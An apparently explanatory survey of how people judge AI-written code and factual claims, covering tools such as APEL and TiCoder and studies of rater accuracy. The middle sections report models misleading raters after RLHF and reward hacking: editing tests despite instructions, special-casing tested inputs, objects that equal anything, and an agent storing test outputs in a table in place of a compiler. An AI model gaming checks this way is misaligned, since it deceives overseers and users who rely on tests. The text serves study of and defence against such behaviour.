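Failures on rare inputs are easy to miss even without an attacker. If a program fails on one input in a hundred and a rater tries five at random, the chance of seeing the failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. It takes about 300 random inputs to raise that chance to 95%. A good guess about where a program might fail is more useful than many random inputs. For example, a rater who suspects that exact halves cause errors can find Program A's fault on the first try.

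Other faults appear only under certain conditions. A web page that requests a weather forecast may work well while the weather service is running and crash when it is down. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study also read code to judge whether it handled such errors, and their agreement with the automatic check was only 0.32. Running the code once would not have helped them much, because the service would normally have been working. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) points to broken forms and outdated information that appear only after someone enters something on a web page, so a rater who just opens the page and looks at it will miss them.

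Correct output also does not show whether another programmer could later understand and change the code. Ten of LEAP's 17 participants said they preferred short or readable suggestions in the letter-pair task, where they expected the code to be useful for other texts. In the dog-statistics task, many looked mainly at the results because they thought the program had to work only once. Ferdowsi and colleagues note that live values do not help people judge the quality of code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review, found that earlier studies of AI-written programs most often measured whether the programs produced the right results.

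A rater who runs a program may still have to read it. In LEAP, people with the live display read less of the code. Reading less saves time on a one-off calculation, but it could be a mistake with a program that will handle customers' data for years.

### Code Arena and similar platforms in 2026

The programs that raters run have become much larger. LMArena, a company that ranks models by users' votes and now calls itself Arena, opened Code Arena in November 2025 to replace WebDev Arena. Its models work as agents that create and edit files, run commands and revise their own work. As LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* explains, users can open the application while a model is still building it, and then compare two applications on three points:

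- Functionality: does the application do what it should?
- Usability: is it clear and responsive?
- Fidelity: does it match the request?

Code Arena thus lets users watch the work in progress, which BigCodeArena avoided so that speed would not influence the vote. LMArena records the delay along with each vote and says it checks whether changes to the site affect voting. In the current version, according to Arena's help pages, the voting buttons appear only after the user has opened previews of both applications. This prevents votes from people who looked at one result or none, but a user can still open both previews and vote without clicking on anything else.

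Researchers can filter out some hasty votes. For their comparison of AI judges, Chi and colleagues kept 6,858 votes from Code Arena users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. If the two platforms measured time the same way, this rule would have excluded at least 72% of the recorded sessions on BigCodeArena.

In July 2026 Arena added databases, user accounts and connections to outside services, along with a terminal and a server that updates the application as the code changes. Users can look at the code and the database as well as the finished pages. Raters can now find some hidden faults, for example by creating an account, logging out, returning and checking whether the application has kept the right data. They also have far more to check. Someone who tests a shop with a log-in page should try to open another customer's orders, which they won't think to do from a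 quick look at the home page.

Similar platforms now cover tasks other than programming. In *Computer Agent Arena*, people judged agents that operate a computer for them. Across 2,201 votes on 12 agents, correctness influenced people's preferences most, and the ranking was very different from those of benchmarks with fixed tasks. This is some evidence that people who can see what a system does don't vote on looks alone, although they can only reward correctness they notice.

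People's votes on Arena also affect scores that no person gives directly. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also used reward models built on millions of its users' preferences to rank models since July 2026. Arena introduced these scores to rate new models while human votes are still coming in. If voters regularly overlook a security flaw, these scores can fail to reflect it too.

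## Can people judge a program from its output on a few chosen inputs?

Raters who run a program can easily choose inputs that don't expose its mistakes. If a model has written several programs for the same request, software can run all of them and look for an input on which they disagree. The rater then only has to say what the right output is. For the shop owner's rounding programs, 3.50 would not help because both return 4. On 2.50, Program A returns 2 and Program B returns 3, so a rater who knows that halves should go up can choose 3 and reject Program A without reading any code.

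*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020), a paper on building programs from examples, defines an input as distinguishing two programs if they give different outputs on it. Well before language models could write code, researchers were using such inputs to work out which program a user wanted. Language models make the method more widely useful because they can turn almost any request into a list of candidate programs.

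### How non-programmers labelled database queries

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested the idea on people who could not have read the programs. Their system, APEL, matches requests in English with queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. One of their example requests is "How old is the youngest person?" APEL works in these steps:

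1. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, writes up to 4,000 queries for the request.
2. Software discards queries that don't run, merges those that return the same results on 1,000 random databases, and keeps the 16 most frequent candidates. A candidate's share of the sample becomes its starting probability.
3. Software builds a small database on which likely candidates return different results.
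4. The rater sees the request, the database and up to six possible outputs, along with "none of the above". The queries stay hidden.
5. Software raises the probability of the queries that return the chosen output and lowers the others.
6. The rater answers up to three questions per request, or fewer if one candidate's probability passes 90%.

For the youngest person, the rater has to choose between 19 and 23. Suppose the first person in the table is 23 and the youngest is 19. A wrong query that returns the first person's age starts with a probability of 60%, and the right query, which returns the lowest age, starts with 40%. (These probabilities are invented.) Zhong and colleagues began by assuming that a rater answers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With three options, including "none of the above", the rater then chooses the right output with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3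 = 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the rater chooses 19, Bayes' theorem gives

P(right query | rater chose 19) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84.

Another correct answer, on a different database, would raise the right query's probability to 0.98 and end the questions. If the rater had chosen 23 by mistake, that probability would have dropped to 0.08, but a correct answer to the next question would bring it back to 0.40.

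A good database separates the candidates and is small enough to read. APEL measures the separation by expected information gain, which is how much, on average, the rater's answer will reduce uncertainty about which query is right. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each candidate's probability. In the example, entropy falls from 0.97 bits to an average of 0.54, a gain of 0.43 bits. If the youngest person came first in the table, the gain would be zero because both queries would return 19.

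To find such a database, software generates many large random ones and keeps the one with the highest gain. It then repeatedly deletes 5% of the records at random, trying up to 20 different deletions if the gain falls. It picks the most informative database it finds with at most 30 records. Raters saw about eight records on average, while the original sample databases averaged about 33,000. Zhong and colleagues also had to keep the data believable, because tables that put the United States in Asia confused raters.

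Running a query on a small database can reveal faults that experts would struggle to see in the code. In one example, the task was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. If Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, this query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets.

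Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who were not computer scientists and had never used SQL. The students labelled 240 requests from Spider, a public dataset for which database experts had written the queries. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request and answered just under two questions about it. The table shows how often each method produced the right query.

| Difficulty | Codex's likeliest query | Students with APEL | Spider's experts | Right query among the candidates |
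|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students matched the experts overall, but the reference labels may have favoured the students. Two of the researchers made these labels by answering APEL's questions themselves, and they corrected 61 of Spider's 240 queries. The experts score 75% only because those 61 queries count as errors. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections, and some of the errors are clear. For "Who is the youngest person?", the experts' query returns one name even when two people tie. Still, the improvement over Codex, from 59% to 75%, is better evidence for APEL than the tie with the experts. But Codex was far weaker than the models of late 2026, whose first attempts would be right more often and leave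 less for raters to correct.

### Approving tests that a model proposes

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, applied a similar method to Python functions. In their tool, TiCoder, the model proposes an expected output along with each input, which makes a unit test for the user to approve or reject. The process runs as follows:

1. The user describes a function, and a model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
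2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that best separates the programs.
4. The user marks the test as right, wrong or undefined, which means that the function isn't meant to handle that input. In one version, the user can also supply the right output.
5. TiCoder removes the programs that contradict the answer and picks another test.
6. After a set number of questions, the user gets the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

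*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a later article by one of TiCoder's developers, gives the example of a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. In one test, the expected output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] is [2, 2]. A user who wants each shared element only once rejects the test, and TiCoder removes the programs that keep duplicates.

To choose a test, TiCoder scores each candidate by counting how many programs pass and how many fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. Suppose eight programs remain. If four pass and four fail, the score is 4/4 = 1, and TiCoder can remove four programs whether the user approves or rejects the test. If one passes and seven fail, the score is 1/7, or about 0.14. Approval would remove seven programs, but if each program is equally likely to be the right one, the user has a one-in-eight chance of approving. On average this test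 removes (1/8) × 7 + (7/8) × 1 = 1.75 programs, compared with four for the even split.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) proves the general rule that a yes-or-no question is most informative when it splits the candidates evenly, if all candidates are equally likely and the answers are truthful. TiCoder's score, however, ignores programs that crash. For a function that needs a non-empty list, the top-ranked test used an empty one. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The right answer was "undefined", which rules out no programs.

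### What the study with 15 programmers found

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them all professional developers, but the original paper lists nine as academics. Each participant did three tasks, one under each condition, and had to say which of five programs, if any, was correct. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty programs, and the researchers took the correct one from a benchmark. In the two TiCoder conditions, participants first judged two tests or supplied the outputs for them. Everyone could run the programs.

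| | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved correctness compared with no tests (p = .001). The improvement from supplying outputs and the differences in time could be due to chance. With both versions of TiCoder, participants reported significantly less cognitive load, a combined rating of factors such as mental demand, effort and stress.

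The shorter list of programs probably explains only part of the gain in correctness. Answering both tests correctly still left three or four of the five programs, so someone picking at random would do only slightly better than with all five. The tests also showed people what the task meant. One task asked for the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence". A participant without tests had to make up an example before they could ask the researchers a clear question about it, while people with tests already had examples to point to.

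Another task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it. In a task about text patterns, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who had to approve or reject them rejected them.

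TiCoder's best-known result, a gain of about 46 percentage points in code accuracy, came from a simulation without human users. Fakhoury and colleagues had models write 100 programs and 50 tests for each of 591 benchmark tasks. A hidden correct program stood in for the user and answered up to five questions without error. They then compared how often TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct with how often a program straight from the model was. They report an average gain of 46 points for the version in which the user supplies outputs, but the gains for the seven models in their detailed results average 33.5 points. The two GPT-4 models gained only 16 to 22 points because they had less room to improve, and both were far weaker than the models of late 2026. Fakhoury and colleagues describe the simulated gains as an upper bound for real users.

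### Wrong answers, shared bugs and hard outputs

If a TiCoder user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder removes every correct program, because they all contradict the answer. The user can then succeed only by noticing that none of the remaining programs is right. Even a careful rater can easily make such a mistake. Someone who answers each question correctly 90% of the time has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting five in a row right, if the errors are independent. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

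APEL tolerates wrong answers better because it lowers a query's probability instead of removing it. The students needed this, since they chose the right output only 72% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues used one student's answers and removed every query that contradicted them, the final accuracy was 67%, compared with 75% for the full method. But the full method also combined several students' answers and gave less weight to students who often disagreed with the others and with Codex, so the eight-point difference doesn't show how much lowering probabilities instead of removing queries helped by itself.

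No answer can help if all the candidates share a bug. If all eight programs for the shop owner use Python's `round`, they all return 2 for 2.50, so TiCoder gives that test a score of 0 and ranks it last, although it would reveal the fault. In APEL's human study, none of the candidates was right for 12% of the requests. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a model that misreads a request the same way every time will still produce programs that agree. Raters could catch some shared bugs by also checking tests on which all the programs agree, but this would take more of their time. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test to see how many errors the extra interruptions would prevent.

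Programs can also agree on every input the software tries but differ on others. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, ran two earlier methods that choose questions from a fixed set of inputs. The simulated user never made a mistake, and the right program was always among the candidates. Even so, both methods ended with a wrong program in about 23% of tasks that involved tables or structured data, mostly because the remaining programs differed only on inputs outside the set.

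Some outputs are too hard for a person to work out. One of APEL's questions required adding 170,115 and 50,456, and others required averaging eight nine-digit numbers. APEL measured difficulty by the number of records, so it treated a short table of huge numbers as easy. Other requests had no clear answer. Students who were asked how many friends Kyle has didn't know what to do because the data included two people named Kyle, and some spent a long time guessing. Paid raters would have the same trouble with a question about the shop owner's refunds.

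### Questions about behaviour instead of outputs

Barnaby and colleagues tried to make the questions easier with a tool called Socrates. In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and edits one photo to show what she means. That edit also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling and one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. An older method might ask her to mark up another photo, perhaps one of a large crowd. Socrates instead describes an imaginary photo of Alice, a smiling person with dark hair and a blonde person who isn't smiling, and asks who should stay unblurred. If she answers "only Alice", that rules out both wrong programs.

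To write such a question, Socrates uses logical analysis to find a condition under which many of the candidate programs must behave differently. It sorts the programs by what they do under that condition, merges them into at most four groups of similar size, and describes each group's behaviour as one answer option. GPT-4o then puts the question into plain language. Nothing verifies this translation, so a mistake in it could mislead the user.

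In a study with 18 computer science students, 88.5% of answers to Socrates' multiple-choice questions were correct, compared with 64.1% when the students had to work out outputs themselves. Average times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds. The gain in accuracy was largest for image search (92% against 58%) and smallest for tables (94% against 87%). Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess, which could account for part of the gain but probably not all of it. If everyone who would have given a wrong output had guessed among four options, accuracy would have risen to about 73%.

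Socrates found the right program in all 157 benchmark tasks, but again the simulated answers were always correct and the right program was always among the candidates. It needed at least four questions per task on average. Someone as accurate as the students would have about a 61% chance (0.885⁴) of answering four in a row correctly, and because Socrates removes programs after each answer, one wrong answer can eliminate the right program.

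All these methods need a set of complete programs to compare. Lahiri points out that producing one takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code, and that results so far come mainly from benchmark problems. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this computation by asking the user questions before the program exists. The tool, Aporia, uses Claude to generate yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" for a website that manages conference papers. Claude turns each answer into a set of tests and then writes code to pass them.

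Fourteen programmers added one feature to such a website with Aporia and another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both tools ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, the programmers described their program's rules without looking at the program. On average, the code contradicted 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. After adjusting for the task and the order of the tools, Kasibatla and colleagues estimate that contradictions were 79% less likely with Aporia. Raters also need to know what a program does, but these participants were designing one and could settle open questions as they liked.

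Aporia's users answered many questions but paid little attention to the tests that came from their answers. Eleven of the 14 said they did not always engage with the tests from either tool, and one described "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions. If Claude misunderstands an answer, it can write a wrong test and then a program that passes it. A user who reads neither the test nor the program may not notice the mistake.

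## Can a wrong program pass the tests a rater writes?

A wrong program can pass a rater's tests if it gives the right output on the inputs the rater tries. Training can make this more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to pass the kind of tests that raters write. The training hardly increased how often its programs were correct, but raters who could run them accepted many more of the wrong ones.

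### Ten students with ten minutes per program

The raters were ten students with Python experience, mostly studying computer science or electronic engineering. They judged solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles, and had ten minutes for each. They could write tests and run the program on them, but the website stopped them from copying the code into ChatGPT. They rated their confidence that each program was correct from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. The reference label was "correct" only if the program passed all of the problem's own unit tests, 34 on average, which people had written without a time limit.

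These raters were probably more careful than most. Wen and colleagues hired 20 students and kept only 10 after a practice round, dropping people who cheated or wrote careless tests.

RLHF normally requires a large collection of human ratings, and none existed for these problems, so the researchers built a substitute. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They defined these as the two tests that the model's programs had passed most often before this training. The substitute's correlation with a rater's verdict was 0.59, slightly below the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63) and above the correlation between a rater's verdict and the program's actual correctness (0.49).

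The students then judged programs from before and after training for the same 250 problems, without knowing which version had written them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the model was trained, raters' approval of its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more correct. On the later programs, the raters did little better than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time. The false positive rates cover only the roughly 100 problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so their increase does not come from a change in which problems the model failed. Nine of the ten raters made more errors on the later programs, although with so few raters the result only just reached statistical significance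 (p = .049). They spent 18 seconds longer on each of these programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so the extra errors did not come from reduced effort.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers. The false positive rate rose by about 24 points, again without a gain in accuracy. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut most texts too short to contain the answer. When they fixed this and other faults in one of the two versions of the experiment, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

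### What got past the raters

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a rater's tests. In one case, a program passed all four of a rater's tests and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The model had never seen the raters' tests, so it could not have memorised them. It had learned to pass two simple tests per problem, and this carried over to other simple tests.

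The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make a program easier to follow. For one problem, the program written before training passed 58.1% of the full tests, and its structure was clear enough for a rater to see that it had missed a condition. The program written after training passed only 32.6%, but the rater could not follow its logic and relied on three tests instead. It passed all three, so the rater approved it.

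Obvious mistakes became rarer too. The students often began by scanning the code for lines that might crash on unusual inputs. In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 roubles. Each has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must determine whether a clerk who starts with no cash can give everyone change. The earlier program read the notes of the previous two people without checking that there were two, and the raters noticed. The later program included that check. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests that a rater wrote.

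### What two tests can miss

Suppose a bug affects 10% of inputs. Two random tests miss it 81% of the time (0.9²), five miss it 59%, and 34 miss it about 3% (0.9³⁴). On these figures alone, a rater who writes two or three tests will miss many bugs that the full APPS tests would catch.

The calculation assumes that the bug and the tests are unrelated. That may be roughly true of a program that nobody has selected for passing tests, but it stops being true once training rewards passing them. Suppose raters run two simple tests on each of 100 wrong programs. In 80 of the programs, the bug shows up on 60% of simple inputs. In the other 20, it shows up only on very large numbers, which raters rarely try. About 13 of the first group (80 × 0.4²) and all 20 of the second pass both tests, so raters accept about 33 of the 100.

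Training then makes programs like those 33 more common, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. If the next 100 wrong programs have the same mix of bugs, 39 have the frequent bug and 61 have the hidden one. Two new simple tests miss the bug in about six of the 39 and all of the 61, so raters accept about 67. The false positive rate has doubled, although the raters test exactly as before. Even ten simple tests would miss the bug in all 61.

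Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only when its program passed all of a problem's tests. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. The raters' confidence also better predicted whether a program was right. This comparison used 160 of the 250 problems. It is the best evidence that the narrow reward, rather than training in general, made the wrong programs so convincing.

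### How far the study carries

The researchers built the reward to imitate raters' testing habits, so training targeted this weakness more directly than training on ratings from many people with different habits would. Ordinary RLHF could still have a similar effect, because a reward model that learns from raters who try two simple inputs will give high scores to programs that work on simple inputs. The trained model had only about seven billion parameters and was far weaker than models of late 2026, which would solve many of these puzzles.

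All the raters could run the programs, so we don't know how they would have done by reading alone. They might have done worse, since the later programs were harder to read. The study shows how a tool can fail when training optimises a model against it, but not that the tool is useless. The same raters rejected about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before that training.

Chandna and colleagues also found faults in the programming experiment. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (words or parts of words). That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the effect on programming. They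 did not repeat the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in training software. The faults weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result by itself, but they don't change the fact that ten people accepted wrong programs after testing them.

### Agents that can see the tests

Wen and colleagues' model had no access to its raters' tests, but a coding agent can often open the test files and sometimes edit them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models were getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code. It also reported that the models showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked.

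*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests by violating their instructions. It changed existing tests so that they contradicted the written task. A test might require a prime-number checker to report that 7 is not prime. The model was told to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so a program could pass only by violating these instructions. When one expected result was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way.

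Some of the models passed by editing the tests, despite being told not to. Others added a special case for the tested input, or returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Some programs counted how often the test had called a function and changed their output based on the count. In each case, a rater who ran the supplied tests would see them all pass.

Later models still did this, but less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports a rate of 37.5% on another set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the instructions warned against it. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Reinforcement learning may make this behaviour more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement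 learning did so in 13.9%, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

Larger programs leave more room for untested faults. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was at most 21 percentage points in projects whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points in projects above 25,000 lines.

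One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the attempts selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

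Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because it could not group records by a column from a second table. A rater who tries one feature at a time would miss this fault. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but some of it probably arises because features are hard to combine. When they added tests that combined features to the visible set, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

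### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Code that passes its tests may be unfit to use, even when nobody has gamed them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects without seeing the tests. Its code passed all of the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main functionality. The reviewers guessed that fixing a passing attempt would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

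For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the automatic tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed would have been rejected.

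Some of these rejections were for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke something else or did not solve the reported problem. The maintainers had no automated checks, so they may have made mistakes. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise the code. METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models could do, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind those of late 2026.

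Ordinary tests can also miss security flaws, like the one in the shop owner's product search. Compagna (2026), writing for the software security company Endor Labs, reported that Claude Fable 5 passed the functional tests on 59.8% of 200 tasks that involved repairing vulnerable code, and the security tests on 19.0%.

Some benchmarks now judge code on more than whether it works. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, describes one called FrontierCode that grades each change with hidden tests and a list of quality criteria. Raters also need both tests and quality criteria if their instructions ask which program is better.

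### Tests that are harder to game

Hiding the tests is the simplest defence. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini hid them from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access restored that performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases for them. They also let the model stop and flag a faulty task for a person. On tasks with two contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

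Hidden tests work only if they differ enough from the visible ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, the raters' own tests were hidden from the model, but its wrong programs passed because those tests resembled the ones used in training. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found the same weakness with coding agents. The researchers hid 30% of each puzzle's tests from the agents, up to a maximum of ten tests. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general. Such a solution might compute the answer for small cases and return 0 for every large one, which passes if the answer is usually 0. An AI judge that read the code caught nearly all the confirmed cases, and the hidden tests added little. But the researchers mostly reviewed solutions that one of their methods had flagged, so they could have missed others.

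New random inputs make memorised answers useless. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, recommends slightly changing any input for which a program seems to have a special case. SpecBench's fake compiler would fail such a check. But random inputs are much less effective at catching rare bugs. A program that fails on one input in a thousand passes 34 random tests 97% of the time, so training against such tests would still reward it almost as much as a correct program. Program A, which rounded the shop owner's 2.50 down to 2, is wrong only when a price is an even number of euros plus exactly 50 cents. This is true of one price in 200, so 34 random prices would miss the bug 84% of the time.

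Property-based testing makes it practical to try far more inputs. The tester states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and software generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it, so the tester doesn't have to work out the expected outputs. For the shop owner, the rule could be that adding one euro to a price adds exactly one euro to the rounded result. Program A breaks this rule at 2.50, because it rounds 2.50 to 2 and 3.50 to 4. It does so for every price ending in .50, which is one price in 100, so a thousand random prices would almost certainly reveal the fault.

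A weak rule can let a bad program through. Program A, for example, satisfies the rule that the rounded price must be within 50 cents of the original. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program that loses items. It passes a test that only checks whether the output is in order, so the test must also check that every item is still there. A rule that the program was never meant to follow raises a false alarm.

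Models can propose the rules, but people still have to check the bugs the models report. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, write property-based tests and report bugs. They reviewed its reports by hand and judged 56% to be valid. The method can therefore find real faults in widely used software, but a rater who believed every report would often be wrong. No study appears to have measured whether property-based tests make raters more accurate.

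Randomly generated inputs also aren't based on what is in the code. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that reads two programs and looks for inputs on which they behave differently. It often found differences that unit tests had missed. Such inputs are useful for the same reason as the questions raters get from tools like APEL. Someone could also pay for raters to have more than ten minutes, but they would have to spend the extra time on unusual inputs rather than additional simple ones.

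Stricter tests can reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, one reason is that developers write tests to check their own change, and these tests can reject a program that solves the problem another way.

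## Does search help raters judge facts?

To check a factual claim, raters have to compare it with what other people have written. This works well when they have good evidence. In one experiment, people judged difficult claims much more accurately with passages from Wikipedia than without. But when people searched the web to check false news stories, they became more likely to believe them.

### Checking a claim in four steps

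Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people whether it is true that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. A rater could check this as follows:

1. Split the sentence into two claims, one about spacecraft and one about moons.
2. Search for evidence on each claim.
3. Judge the sources. A page written before 2013 may give only 13 moons, because astronomers found the fourteenth that year.
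4. Compare the evidence with the claims. A page about Voyager 2's visit in 1989 does not rule out a visit by another spacecraft.

Raters can make mistakes at every step. A rater who overlooks a claim while splitting a text will never search for it, and people split texts differently. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), two annotators divided three German administrative documents into single facts. Their agreement varied widely, even though the researchers had revised the detailed guidelines several times. At the search step, a rater who pastes in the whole claim may find mostly copies of it.

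Judging a source includes checking whether it suits the question, as well as whether it exists and matches the answer. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined citations by ten models that search the web. It scored whether each source suited the question and whether the answer reported the source accurately, and found a trade-off between the two. Up to 90% of users saw at least one misleading citation.

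Even with identical evidence, raters often disagree about what it shows. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators compared claims with the same web results, up to ten per claim, and agreed on 78% of the claims (0.50 after correcting for chance). Two annotators in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) agreed on 88% of 49 claims. One of them later accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, probably because the model was stricter about overstatement. For example, a claim might say that a treatment "cures" an illness when the source says only that it helps. Raters also commonly make plain mistakes. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), annotators judged whether a model had reasoned correctly about a document, and the researchers revised 65 annotations after re-examining 106 cases.

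Going through all four steps is expensive. The annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) checked claims in AI answers from scratch and recorded the web address and passage they relied on, which cost about $7.50 per claim. Two other people later judged 50 of the claims using the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. This suggests that comparing a claim with a passage is fairly easy once someone has found the right one, though it does not show that another rater would have found the same passage.

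### Passages or an explanation?

Si and colleagues tested how well people judge claims when someone else has done the searching. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each and told them not to search the internet. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Half were false, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

The crowdworkers were in five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten passages that software had retrieved from Wikipedia. The third group saw an explanation that ChatGPT generated from the same passages, including a judgment of whether the claim was true. The fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth group saw two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false.

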